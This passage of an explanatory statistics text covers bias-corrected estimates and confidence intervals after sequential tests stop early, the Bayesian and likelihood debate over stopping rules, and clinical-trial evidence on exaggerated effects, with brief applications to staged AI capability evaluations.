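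A *median-unbiased* estimate is too high as often as it is too low. Constructing one requires ranking the possible results by how strongly they support an effect, which is not straightforward when a test can stop at either of two stages. For example, a mean of 0.25 after 100 observations is larger than a mean of 0.23 after 200, but it rests on half as much data. The usual convention, *stagewise ordering*, ranks any early stop for success above any full-length result, and ranks results within a stage by size. The median-unbiased estimate is then the value of $\theta$ at which the test would have a 50% chance of producing a result at least as strong as the one observed.

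For the early stop at 0.25, the results at least as strong are the first-batch means of 0.25 or more. All of them lie beyond the boundary, so the stopping rule does not affect their probability:

$$P(\theta) = 1-\Phi\big(10\,(0.25-\theta)\big)$$

This is the formula for a fixed sample of 100, and it equals 50% at $\theta = 0.25$. But the early stops rank above the full-length result and add to its $P(\theta)$, which lowers its estimate from 0.150 to 0.144.

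By the same reasoning, both estimates also leave the result unchanged after a first-look stop for futility, so neither would correct a safety evaluation that ends after its first stage because the model looks weak. Their one advantage over Whitehead's method is that, after an early stop, they don't require any knowledge of the later stages.

### Comparing a test only with others that stopped at the same stage

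A *maximum likelihood estimate* is the value of $\theta$ under which the observed data would be most probable. For normal data it is the ordinary mean, with or without a stopping rule. The *conditional* version divides the probability of the data by the probability of stopping at that stage, so that it compares an early stop only with other early stops. For a stop at the first look, it solves

$$\hat\theta_c = \hat\theta - \frac{\phi(2.18-10\hat\theta_c)}{10\,\big(1-\Phi(2.18-10\hat\theta_c)\big)}$$

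This is Whitehead's equation with the conditional bias in place of the overall bias. Its solution is the true mean at which early-stopped tests give an average estimate of 0.25. Early-stopped tests of a treatment with no effect give an average estimate of 0.253, slightly above this test's 0.25, so the solution is slightly below zero.

The conditional estimate becomes absurd when a result only just crosses the boundary:

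| Mean at the first look | Bias-adjusted | Penalised | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.200 | 0.009 | −4.78 |
| 0.23 | 0.210 | 0.050 | −0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.230 | 0.120 | −0.035 |
| 0.30 | 0.284 | 0.246 | 0.224 |
| 0.40 | 0.396 | 0.392 | 0.391 |

Early-stopped tests normally clear the boundary by some margin. The lower the true mean, the smaller their average margin, because a test that needs extreme luck to cross at all will usually only just do so. To make a margin of 0.002 typical, the true mean has to be about −4.8. Close to the boundary, the estimate is approximately

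$$\hat\theta_c \approx 0.218 - \frac{1}{100\,(\hat\theta - 0.218)}$$

which falls without limit as the margin shrinks. With a true mean of −4.8, the test would have practically no chance of stopping early. The conditional method disregards this, because it takes the early stop as given.

Tarima and Flournoy compared the two estimates in the 100,000 simulated tests of their 2019 paper. The *mean squared error* is the average of the squared errors, so it reflects both bias and spread.

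| True mean and stage | Naive: bias | Naive: standard deviation | Naive: mean squared error | Conditional: bias | Conditional: standard deviation | Conditional: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, early stop | +0.252 | 0.032 | 0.065 | −0.187 | 0.314 | 0.133 |
| 0, full length | −0.002 | 0.069 | 0.005 | +0.003 | 0.074 | 0.006 |
| 0.218, early stop | +0.080 | 0.060 | 0.010 | −0.136 | 0.297 | 0.107 |
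| 0.218, full length | −0.040 | 0.058 | 0.005 | +0.006 | 0.085 | 0.007 |

In full-length tests, the conditional estimate removes most of the bias and modestly increases the spread. After early stops, it overcorrects, and its mean squared error is twice that of the naive estimate in one case and eleven times in the other.

Those figures probably make the conditional estimate look better than it is. When the true mean is zero, about 5% of early stops have a first-look mean between 0.218 and 0.22, and the exact solution for all of them is below −4.7. These cases alone would push the standard deviation above 1, so the simulation presumably searched for the maximum over a limited range. The exact conditional estimate has no finite average after an early stop.

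For early stops with a true mean of zero, the exact conditional estimate is still closer to the truth than the naive one about 59% of the time. It performs well when the result is well past the boundary and very badly when the result is close to it.

Marschner and colleagues' *penalised* estimate, which Robertson and colleagues included in their study of intervals, applies only part of the conditional correction. The correction's weight is chosen so that a result exactly on the boundary gives an estimate of zero. In this design the weight is 0.86. The estimate then stays positive after every stop for success and never diverges. But zero was chosen for consistency with the decision to stop, and the estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased in either sense.

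Michael Hughes and Stuart Pocock proposed a Bayesian approach for trials that stop early, which shrinks the estimate towards what people expected beforehand (the prior). If the prior expectation is zero and carries as much weight as 100 observations, a mean of 0.25 from 100 observations becomes 0.125. The result depends on the prior, and Hughes and Pocock warned that an overly hopeful one would hardly shrink the estimate.

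### How much information the stopping stage carries

A more general reason for the conditional estimate's wide spread is that the stopping stage is itself evidence about $\theta$. In this design, a test stops early 12% of the time if the true mean is 0.1 and 79% of the time if it is 0.3, so learning only that a test stopped early makes the higher value more credible.

*Fisher information* measures how precisely data can determine $\theta$. Each normal observation with standard deviation 1 carries one unit, and without a stopping rule the variance of the mean is one divided by the total. If the true mean is 0.218, half of the tests take 100 observations and half take 200, so the average is 150 units. In their 2022 paper, Tarima and Flournoy split this total into the information in the stopping stage $D$ and the information that remains once $D$ is known:

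$$\mathcal I_{\text{total}} = \mathcal I_D + \mathcal I_{\text{rest}}$$

With $a = 2.18 - 10\theta$ as the distance from the true value to the boundary, the first part is

$$\mathcal I_D = 100\cdot\frac{\phi(a)^2}{\Phi(a)\,(1-\Phi(a))}$$

At $\theta = 0.218$ this comes to about 64 of the 150 units. An analysis that conditions on the stage discards them and uses the other 86, an average of 36 units after an early stop and 136 after a full-length test. The 100 observations from an early stop therefore give this analysis only about 36 units of information, or about 10 if the true mean is zero.

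The ordinary likelihood is the probability of everything the testers observed, including when they stopped, and its expected information is the full 150 units. As the 2019 paper correctly states, 64 of those units are lost only when the analyst divides the likelihood by the probability of stopping at that stage. The 2022 paper goes too far in concluding that all likelihood-based inference loses the information in the stopping stage.

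The 2019 paper makes a different mistake, however, when it suggests that the option to stop early also reduces the information in the ordinary analysis. For normal data with a known variance, the observed information equals the number of observations, whatever their values. It is 100 after an early stop and 200 after a full-length test, the same as in fixed samples of those sizes. The stopping rule lowers the average information only by making some tests shorter.

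### Corrected intervals

The stagewise ordering also gives an interval, which contains every value of $\theta$ for which $P(\theta)$ is between 2.5% and 97.5%. For the early stop at 0.25, the formula is the same as for a fixed sample, so the interval is the naive one, 0.054 to 0.446.

For the full-length test at 0.15, the ordering does matter. The naive interval runs from 0.011 to 0.289 and excludes zero. But the result is 2.12 standard errors from zero, short of the 2.18 that Pocock's rule requires, so the test found no significant effect. The stagewise interval runs from −0.002 to 0.285 and includes zero, consistent with the test.

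A *repeated confidence interval* uses the stopping boundary as its multiplier in place of 1.96. Testers can calculate one at every look:

$$\hat\theta_k \pm \frac{c_k}{\sqrt{n_{(k)}}}$$

where $c_k$ is the boundary at look $k$ and $n_{(k)}$ the number of observations so far. For the early stop at 0.25 this gives 0.25 ± 0.218, or 0.032 to 0.468. The boundaries ensure that, in 95% of tests, the intervals from all the planned looks would contain the true value at once. Whichever look turns out to be the last, its interval therefore has at least 95% coverage over all tests.

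Robertson, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I*, point out what this makes possible. A stagewise interval is valid only if the testers followed a rule they had set in advance. A repeated interval is valid however they decided to stop, even if they ran out of money or changed their minds. The price is width: 11% more than the naive interval at the first look of this design, and 43% more under the O'Brien-Fleming boundary of 2.80 in MUSEC. (Confidence sequences extend the same guarantee to an unlimited number of looks.)

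None of this restores coverage among early stops when the true effect is zero. A test stops for success only when the result excludes zero, and an interval that agrees with the test must also exclude zero, so every such interval misses the true effect. An interval can have correct coverage among early stops only if it sometimes includes zero after the test has rejected zero.

The *exact conditional interval* has 95% coverage within each stopping stage. For the early stop at 0.25, it runs from −0.91 to 0.42, more than three times the width of the naive interval. A *restricted* version drops the values of $\theta$ for which the probability of stopping at that stage is 2.5% or less. This raises the lower end to 0.022 and recovers some of the information that conditioning discarded, but it also prevents the interval from ever containing zero after an early stop.

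Robertson and colleagues compared these methods in their 100,000 simulated versions of MUSEC.

| Interval | Coverage, all trials | Average width, all trials | Coverage, early stops | Average width, early stops | Early stops where it excludes zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 94.5% | 0.203 | 90.7% | 0.225 | 100% |
| Stagewise | 95.2% | 0.211 | 93.0% | 0.234 | 100% |
| Repeated | 97.3% | 0.240 | 99.5% | 0.334 | 100% |
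| Exact conditional | 95.4% | 0.386 | 97.0% | 0.673 | 18% |
| Restricted conditional | 95.4% | 0.227 | 97.0% | 0.242 | 100% |
| Penalised likelihood | 98.8% | 0.271 | 99.3% | 0.298 | 100% |

The stagewise interval does slightly better than the naive one after early stops only because the two use different formulas for the standard error of a difference between proportions. The exact conditional interval includes zero in 82% of the trials that stopped because the extract worked, and Robertson and colleagues note that the literature advises against using this interval in that situation. They also tried a parametric bootstrap interval, which covered the true effect in only 82% of early stops.

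In these simulations, the restricted interval has good coverage and little extra width. But the true effect was substantial, at 13.7 percentage points. With no effect, the restricted interval's coverage among early stops would be zero, like that of the naive interval.

### What the reviews recommend

The 2022 paper by Robertson and colleagues recommends that investigators choose an estimation method before the trial begins, using simulations of bias and spread over a range of plausible true effects. It does not name a best method. It also recommends that they report an unbiased or bias-reduced estimate alongside the naive one, and say which corrected estimate is primary so that nobody can pick the most flattering afterwards. Their companion paper on intervals also recommends choosing the interval in advance.

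In MUSEC, which ran to its second stage, the choice of correction determines whether the estimate goes up or down. The naive estimate was a benefit of 13.7 percentage points. Corrections that average over all stopping stages lower it to between 12.8 and 13.4 points. Conditional corrections raise it to 17.2 or 19.1, because trials that continue tend to underestimate the effect. The researchers slightly prefer conditional estimates but acknowledge that the field has no consensus. In their simulations of MUSEC with a true effect of 14 points, the conditional estimates had standard errors about a third larger than that of the naive estimate.

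Their suggestion that close agreement between the naive and corrected estimates is reassuring needs care after an early stop. At the first look, the unbiased and median-unbiased estimates equal the naive one by construction, so agreement between them is no evidence that the bias is small. Showing how large the bias would be for each plausible true effect, together with the probability of stopping early, as they also suggest, works better in this case.

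Robertson and colleagues also suggest that bias may matter less after a stop for futility, since nobody then claims that the treatment works. But in a safety evaluation, people rely on the finding that a model is too weak to be dangerous, so underestimating its capability at that point can do the most harm.

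## Argument: whether the stopping rule should affect the reported uncertainty

The corrections for early stopping all rely on results that a test could have produced but did not. Many statisticians, most of them Bayesians, hold that such results are irrelevant to interpreting the observed data, and therefore that an estimate needs no correction for the stopping rule. Others defend the ordinary estimate with theorems about large samples.

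### Nine heads and three tails

Suppose that a researcher tosses a coin 12 times, gets 9 heads and 3 tails, with a tail on the last toss, and wonders whether the coin favours heads. If she had planned exactly 12 tosses, the one-sided p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives at least 9 heads:

$$\frac{220+66+12+1}{4096} = 0.073$$

If she had instead planned to stop at the third tail, a more extreme result would be a longer wait for that tail. The p-value is then the probability of needing at least 12 tosses, which means getting at most two tails in the first 11:

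$$\frac{1+11+55}{2048} = 0.033$$

At the 5% level, only the second plan gives a significant result, although the tosses are identical.

Let $p$ be the coin's probability of heads. The likelihood is $220\,p^9(1-p)^3$ under the first plan and $55\,p^9(1-p)^3$ under the second. The constants count the possible orders of the tosses and do not depend on $p$. Both likelihoods therefore peak at $p = 0.75$, the maximum likelihood estimate. Under either plan, the data are 4.8 times as probable if $p$ is 0.75 as if the coin is fair.

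The *likelihood principle* holds that two results provide the same evidence about an unknown quantity if their likelihoods are proportional, as these two are. The British statistician George Barnard argued from the late 1940s that stopping rules are irrelevant for this reason, and James Berger and Robert Wolpert defended the principle in a 1988 book. One argument for the principle is that the p-value depends on the researcher's intentions. If she forgot which plan she was following, nobody could calculate the p-value, even though the coin and the tosses would be the same.

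In 1962, Allan Birnbaum argued more formally that the likelihood principle follows from two principles that many frequentists accept. The first is that if a random draw determines which of two experiments someone performs, only the experiment performed matters. The second is that features of the data whose probability does not depend on the unknown quantity carry no evidence about it. Statisticians still disagree about whether his proof is sound.

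### Why the truncation cancels

It may seem odd that stopping early changes the distribution of the estimate and leaves the likelihood alone. The sampling distribution fixes the true value and considers all possible data, while the likelihood fixes the data and considers all possible true values. In the two-measurement example, the density of an early stop is the probability of stopping times the truncated density:

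$$\Pr(D=1)\cdot\frac{\phi(x_1-\theta)}{\Pr(D=1)} = \phi(x_1-\theta)$$

The probability of stopping cancels, and the only part of the rule that remains is the condition that $x_1$ is at least 2.18, which does not involve $\theta$.

Tarima and Flournoy (2022) compare three designs: a fixed sample, a test that stops if the first batch is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, and the same test with a threshold of 2.78. If all three run to the end and produce the same data, they have the same likelihood function and so the same maximum likelihood estimate. For the full-length test that ended with a mean of 0.15, a likelihood analysis gives the same answer under all three designs. The stagewise interval, which ran from −0.002 to 0.285 under Pocock's boundary, would change with the boundary.

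The cancellation requires that the stopping rule use only data in the report. If testers stop because of a result they leave out, the decision to stop is itself evidence about $\theta$. The argument changes for the same reason when a developer withholds the data and publishes only a verdict.

### Bayesian calibration

A Bayesian analysis multiplies the prior by the likelihood to get the *posterior*, a distribution of belief about the true value after seeing the data. If the likelihood and the prior are the same under two stopping rules, so is the posterior. In the earlier example, the test stopped early with a mean of 0.25, and the prior was centred on zero with as much weight as 100 observations. As a normal distribution, this prior has a standard deviation of 0.1. The posterior then has a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{200} = 0.071$.

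The 95% *credible interval*, which has a 95% posterior probability of containing the true value, runs from −0.014 to 0.264. These figures would be the same for a fixed sample of 100 or any other stopping rule that could have led to these data.

To see in what sense that probability is right, imagine many treatments whose true effects follow the prior, each tested once with the two-look Pocock design. About 6% of the tests stop early. Their naive estimates average 0.279, but the true effects behind them average only 0.140, and so do the posterior means. The shrinkage towards zero exactly offsets the selection of lucky results. Statisticians call such a posterior *calibrated*. But the calibration holds on average over the prior, and not at each true value:

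| True mean | Tests that stop early | Naive interval: coverage, early stops | Credible interval: coverage, early stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 0% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 11.9% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 79.4% | 97% | 52% |
| Average over the prior | 6.2% | 77% | 95% |

The 52% results from the prior rather than from early stopping. Even with a fixed sample of 100, the credible interval would contain a true mean of 0.3 only 41% of the time, because the prior gives an effect that large a very low probability and pulls the estimate towards zero.

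The same kind of calibration holds for hypothesis tests. A *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If the two hypotheses start out equally credible, it equals the posterior odds. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeats a simulation by the psychologist Rouder (2014). Under the null hypothesis, the data had a mean of zero, and under the alternative, each experiment had its own true mean, drawn from a standard normal distribution. With 20,000 experiments of each kind and 10 observations per experiment, the posterior odds were accurate. For example, among experiments with odds of 3.5 to 1 for the null, about 3.5 times as many came from the null as from the alternative. Rouder found the same agreement when he stopped each experiment as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1 in either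 direction, or after 25 observations.

Each data sequence at which an experiment would stop with odds of 10 to 1 for the alternative is ten times as probable under the alternative as under the null, so the set of all such sequences is too. The stopping rule determines which sequences are in the set, but it does not change the odds for any of them. Some AI evaluators already use posteriors to decide when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool that ends benchmark runs once a credible interval is narrow enough.

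### The frequentist reply

Frequentists object to assigning a distribution to a drug's effect, because the drug has one true effect. A regulator wants to know how often a procedure will approve useless drugs, and that rate depends on the stopping rule. On this view, the two coin-tossing plans should have different p-values because they are procedures with different error rates.

The objection is strongest when the party that chooses when to stop also has an interest in the result. If a company may look at its data as often as it likes and stop when the naive interval lies away from zero, it will eventually get such an interval for a useless drug. A Bayesian with a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally likely, is no better protected, because the credible interval is then the same as the naive one. The prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 helps for a while. Its credible interval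 excludes zero only if the sample mean is at least

$$1.96\sqrt{1+100/n}$$

standard errors from zero, which is 2.77 after 100 observations and 2.15 after 500. But the threshold keeps falling towards 1.96, and with no limit on the number of looks the data will cross it sooner or later.

Bayesians can answer that this prior gives no probability to an effect of exactly zero. Anyone who thinks the drug may be useless should treat that as a separate hypothesis and calculate a Bayes factor, which limits how often the company can mislead them by choosing when to stop. If the drug is useless, the Bayes factor against that hypothesis averages 1 at every look, and no stopping rule can raise the average. Since the Bayes factor is never negative, it can reach 20 in at most 5% of such tests, however often the company looks. De Heide and Grünwald explain that this guarantee holds whenever the null hypothesis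 completely specifies the distribution of the data. With some exceptions, it fails when the null leaves something unspecified, such as a success rate that two groups share.

Bayesian methods can meet the frequentist's demand in some cases, but the posterior's independence from the stopping rule is not enough to ensure this. In *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) trace much of the confusion to the fact that authors who agree that Bayesian methods can "handle" optional stopping often mean different things by it. They may mean that the analysis gives the same answer under every stopping rule, that it stays calibrated over the prior, or that it limits false positives.

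### Priors that nobody believes

De Heide and Grünwald's main objection is that calibration averaged over the prior is informative only if the prior describes what the researcher expects. Many researchers use default priors that they chose for mathematical convenience.

One example is the default Bayesian t-test, which uses a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution as its prior for effect size. If the standard version is applied to the growth of corn in metres, it gives a probability of more than one in twenty that a new fertiliser will make the plants at least six metres taller. De Heide and Grünwald therefore fixed the true effect at a plausible value, 0.3 standard deviations, instead of drawing it from the prior. With 10 observations per experiment, the posterior odds were roughly right. When experiments could stop as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1, with a limit of 25 observations, the stated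 odds were clearly too high on average among those that stopped early. Other plausible effects gave similar results.

Some default priors depend on the stopping rule. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for a coin's probability of heads, has one form for a fixed number of tosses and another for tossing until a set number of tails. For the 9 heads and 3 tails, the posterior mean is 0.731 under the first plan and 0.760 under the second, so a Bayesian who uses this prior violates the likelihood principle. Few people seem to hold the prior as a belief. With a fixed number of tosses, it makes a coin that lands the same way at least 99% of the time ten times as probable as one within a percentage point of fair. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would accept a bet that is favourable under it, and most refused.

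In regression, a popular default prior depends on the design of the experiment. If a researcher plans 40 pots of wheat but looks at the results after 23, it is unclear which design should set the prior. The default Bayes factor for comparing two proportions, such as two pass rates, has a similar problem. De Heide and Grünwald judge that it fails on prior calibration, calibration at fixed true values and control of false positives.

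Rouder replied to earlier critics that they were judging Bayesian statistics by frequentist standards. De Heide and Grünwald agree that a researcher who truly believes her prior can ignore the stopping rule. They also concede that calibration at fixed true values is imperfect even without early stopping, but they argue that the errors are mild when the sample size is fixed and much larger when it is flexible. They add that Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of the subjective Bayesian school, both warned against taking any exact prior too seriously.

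Felix Schönbrodt and colleagues offered another defence in a 2017 simulation study. In their simulations, the default Bayesian t-test with early stopping could have good error rates and needed considerably fewer observations on average than the standard t-test. With a threshold of 7 to 1, it missed effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations less than 4% of the time. De Heide and Grünwald accept this result, but point out that it supports the procedure as a frequentist test and does not show that odds of 7 to 1 mean what they appear to mean.

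Their argument gives a good reason to report results under several priors. For the early stop with an estimate of 0.25, the posterior mean would be 0.05 with a prior standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.20 with one of 0.2. The same data from a fixed sample would be just as sensitive to the prior, but a test that stops early for success combines a high estimate with a small sample, which is when the choice of prior matters most.

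### Theorems in defence of the ordinary mean

A third group defends the ordinary sample mean without appeal to priors. Berckmoes, Ivanova and Molenberghs (2017), in *On the sample mean after a group sequential trial*, prove a limit on the overall bias for normal data and almost any stopping rule that uses the running totals. With $L$ interim looks, at $m_1, \dots, m_L$ observations, and a maximum of $n$ observations,

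$$|\text{bias}| \le \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\sigma\left(\frac{L}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m_1}} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m_L}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one observation. For the Pocock design with two batches of 100, the limit is 0.136, nearly seven times the largest bias that can occur. Its value lies in its generality. The bias disappears as the first batch grows, so they recommend not making that batch too small.

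In one of their examples, the true effect is zero and the trial stops after $m$ observations if their total is positive, and otherwise after $2m$. The bias is $0.2/\sqrt{m}$, which shrinks to zero as $m$ grows but is always a fifth of the first batch's standard error. The mean squared error is $3/(4m)$, halfway between those of fixed samples of $m$ and $2m$. By that measure, stopping early reduces accuracy only because the sample is smaller.

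Confidence intervals are harder to defend, because their width shrinks along with the bias. The 2017 paper concludes that naive intervals become valid if the interim looks stay where they are and the final sample grows. A simple case contradicts this. Suppose that the true effect is zero and that a trial stops at its only interim look if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. That happens in 5% of trials, and all their intervals miss zero. The other 95% go on to a vastly larger sample and have the usual 95% coverage. Overall coverage is $0.95 \times 0.95$, or about 90%. (The theorem assumes that the probability of stopping changes continuously with the data, but smoothing the rule slightly would hardly change this figure.)

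A later paper sets more useful conditions. Berckmoes, Ivanova and Molenberghs (2018), in *On asymptotic normality in estimation after a group sequential trial*, let all the batches grow in proportion. In their main example, the trial stops at a look with $m$ observations if the total is at least $Cm^\gamma$ from zero in either direction, where $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants. For observations with standard deviation 1, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt m$, so the boundary is $Cm^{\gamma-1/2}$ standard errors from zero. This determines what happens at the first look as the trial grows:

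| $\gamma$ | Boundary in standard errors | If the true mean is zero | If the true mean is a fixed $\mu \neq 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | shrinks to zero | always stops | always stops |
| 1/2 (Pocock) | stays at $C$ | may stop or continue | always stops |
| 3/4 | grows without limit | never stops | always stops |
| 1 | grows without limit | never stops | stops if $\mu$ is more than $C$ from zero, continues if less |

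They prove that the naive interval becomes valid in all these cases except when a Pocock boundary is used and the effect is zero, or when $\gamma$ is 1 and the true mean is exactly $C$ or $-C$. In every valid case, the outcome of the interim look becomes certain, so the stopping rule no longer truncates the distribution of the estimate.

This is why the theorem is compatible with the mixture of truncated distributions that Tarima and Flournoy find at every sample size. They let the true effect shrink with the standard error, so the interim decision stays uncertain. The exception for a Pocock boundary with zero effect is one of their cases.

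Berckmoes and colleagues play down that exception because investigators rarely use Pocock's boundary and often prefer O'Brien-Fleming's, which they represent by $\gamma = 0$. But they keep the constant $C$ fixed as the trial grows, whereas a real O'Brien-Fleming design increases it. In the robot test with 100 attempts, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary was 11 successes above half. If the testers planned 10,000 attempts and kept a boundary of 11 successes above or below half, the count at the first look, after 2,000 attempts, would have a standard deviation of about 22. Luck alone would then stop more than 60% of tests of a system whose true rate was 50%. To keep the false positive rate at 5%, the testers would have to raise the boundary to about 102. The boundary would then stay the same number of standard errors from zero at every planned sample size, as Pocock's does. The exception therefore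 applies to any design that holds its false positive rate fixed by scaling its boundary like this.

Berckmoes and colleagues also simulated trials with interim looks after the first and second of three equal batches. They report coverage close to 95% in all cases with at least 50 observations per batch, which is generous for at least one case. If the true effect is zero and the stopping boundary is two standard errors in either direction, the naive interval misses zero whenever the trial stops early. This is almost the same as applying an ordinary 5% test at three looks, and coverage is about 90%.

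The estimate can also have a lopsided distribution even when coverage is near 95%. In another of their examples, the true effect is zero and the trial stops halfway if the total is negative. The estimate is too low in 62.5% of trials at every sample size, yet the naive interval has exactly 95% coverage.

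## Observation: clinical trials that stopped early, and the reporting rules that followed

Researchers can measure the error in a stopped trial's estimate directly in a simulation, where the programmer sets the true effect. Nobody knows the true effect of a real treatment, so researchers instead compare estimates from trials that stopped early with estimates from other trials of the same treatment. They have found a large difference, and statisticians disagree about how much of it early stopping causes.

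### Few events and large effects

Victor Montori and colleagues published the first large survey, *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, in the medical journal JAMA in 2005. They found 143 such trials, 92 of them in leading medical journals. *The orthopaedic trauma literature*, a review of trials in surgery, summarises the main figures. The trials had recruited an average of 63% of their planned patients and stopped after a median of 66 *events*, meaning patients who had the outcome under study, such as a death or a stroke. The median *relative risk*, which is the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was 0.53, a 47% reduction in risk.

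Most of these reports omitted information a reader would need to correct the estimate. Montori and colleagues counted 48 that omitted whether a stopping rule had informed the decision to stop, 45 that omitted the interim look at which the trial ended, and 28 that omitted the planned sample size. Only 14 of the 143 included an analysis adjusted for the interim looks.

The survey also found that the odds of a large effect were 28 times as high in trials with few events. A stopping boundary would produce this pattern by itself. With two groups of equal size and $E$ events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk is roughly $2/\sqrt{E}$. A typical O'Brien-Fleming boundary for a look at half the planned data is 2.96 standard errors, so the trial can stop only if the relative risk is below

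$$\exp\!\left(-2.96\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{E}}\right)$$

| Events at the interim look | Highest relative risk that stops the trial | Smallest risk reduction a stopped trial can report |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 66 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 200 | 0.66 | 34% |
| 500 | 0.77 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 17% |

At the survey's median of 66 events, this boundary requires an observed risk reduction of at least 52%, close to the median reduction that Montori and colleagues found. Some of those treatments may really have halved the risk. But if a treatment cuts the risk by only 20%, a trial of that size can cross the boundary only by greatly overestimating the effect.

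Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials based on a real one that they considered typical of Montori's collection. The real trial compared low-dose warfarin with placebo for preventing repeat blood clots, in 508 patients followed for an average of 2.1 years. At 7.2 clots per 100 patient-years on placebo, about 38 patients in the placebo group would have a clot. To cross a stopping boundary of 2.96, the warfarin group could have no more than 15, a reduction of about 61%. If warfarin really prevented 30% of clots, every trial that stopped at this boundary would report at least twice the true benefit.

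Picking out significant results from small trials inflates effects in much the same way as early stopping, even if no one looked at the data early. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* examined statistically significant findings from surgical trials. These trials had 81 patients on average and reported an average risk reduction of 61%.

### Stopped trials against other trials of the same question

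To find out how far off the stopped trials were, the same research group looked for completed trials that addressed the same question as each stopped trial, and compared the relative risks. Briel, Lane and colleagues (2009) published the protocol in advance in *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*.

Dirk Bassler and colleagues reported the results in JAMA in 2010. They matched 91 trials that had stopped early, covering 63 questions, with 424 trials that had not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.77. If the relative risk in the completed trials of a drug were 0.80, it would typically be 0.57 in a stopped trial, so a 20% reduction in risk would look like a 43% reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

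The large gaps, with a ratio below 0.75, occurred where the stopped trial had fewer than 500 events. Whether the trial had a formal stopping rule made no difference to the gap. This fits the theory, since such a rule limits errors in the decision but not in the estimate.

### Is the comparison fair?

Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes objected in a 2010 letter to JAMA that comparing trials stopped early with completed trials did not measure bias fairly. Manjula Schou and Ian Marschner worked out the objection mathematically in 2013. Completed trials with an interim look tend to underestimate the effect, because trials whose interim results were high by chance have already stopped. The difference between the two groups' average estimates is therefore larger than the difference between either average and the true effect.

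The two-look Pocock design from the earlier sections shows the size of the effect:

| True mean | Average estimate, stopped trials | Average estimate, completed trials | Stopped divided by completed | Stopped divided by true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.267 | 0.089 | 3.01 | 2.67 |
| 0.218 | 0.298 | 0.178 | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.231 | 1.45 | 1.12 |

In the last row, stopped trials report an effect 45% larger than completed ones do, but they exaggerate the true effect by only 12%.

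It is hard to say how much of the 0.71 this explains. Many of the 424 completed trials may never have had an interim look that could stop them, and their estimates would not be too low for this reason. Real differences between trials also contribute to the gap. If a drug works better at a higher dose or in sicker patients, trials with those features are more likely to stop early, and their larger estimates are partly correct. Publication bias has the opposite effect. If small disappointing trials go unpublished, the published completed trials are also too favourable, and the gap understates the error. The 0.71 is therefore good reason to expect later trials to find a smaller effect, but it is not a correction factor.

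Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn (2009) concluded, more reassuringly, that under a well-designed monitoring plan, stopping after collecting at least half the planned information has a negligible effect on estimation. Whether the effect is negligible depends on which trials are averaged. In trials with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, one look at the halfway point and a 90% chance of detecting the true effect, the estimate is about 8% too high on average. Among the 31% of these trials that stop at the halfway look, it is about 50% too high on average.

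### What happens if a meta-analysis leaves stopped trials out

A *meta-analysis* pools the results of several trials, usually giving more weight to larger ones. Schou and Marschner showed that leaving out trials that stopped early, as a precaution against exaggerated results, biases the pooled estimate, while including them leaves practically no bias.

The reason is easiest to see with a true mean of 0.218 in the Pocock design. Half the trials stop with 100 observations and are 0.080 too high on average. The other half finish with 200 and are 0.040 too low. If we weight each error by the number of observations, the two groups cancel:

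$$0.5\times 100\times 0.080 \;-\; 0.5\times 200\times 0.040 = 0$$

Testers decide whether to collect each batch before they see it, so each batch they collect is unbiased, and the errors of all the observations add up to zero on average. In a pool of many trials, the overestimates in the short trials exactly offset the underestimates in the long ones. Removing the stopped trials lowers the pooled estimate from 0.218 to 0.178, and collecting more trials does not correct this error.

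Leaving out trials that stopped early also makes the pooled result look too precise. A completed trial with 200 observations gets a weight of 200. But when the pool contains only completed trials, a trial's completion carries no information, and with a true mean of 0.218 each trial provides only as much information as 136 observations. With a true mean of 0.3, that falls to about 122, and the trials underestimate the mean by more. Schou and Marschner found a general pattern in which the more biased the completed trials are, the more a meta-analysis overweights them.

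The cancellation requires weights proportional to the amount of data. A *random-effects* meta-analysis, which allows for real differences between trials, weights them more equally, and fully equal weights would make the pooled estimate in this example 0.020 too high. The cancellation also requires that the other trials exist. A striking early result may discourage researchers from starting or finishing them, leaving readers with only the exaggerated estimate. Prutsky, Domecq and colleagues (2013), in *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, designed a study of how often researchers keep investigating a question after a trial has stopped for benefit.

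We can infer little from this evidence about how large the error is in staged AI evaluations. Montori's and Bassler's trials all stopped because the treatment seemed to work, while a safety evaluation usually stops because the model seems weak. Bassler's method also needs several independent tests of the same thing. The cancellation requires later stages to add to the same measurement, and in AI evaluations they often do not.

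### Two trials that stopped at their first look

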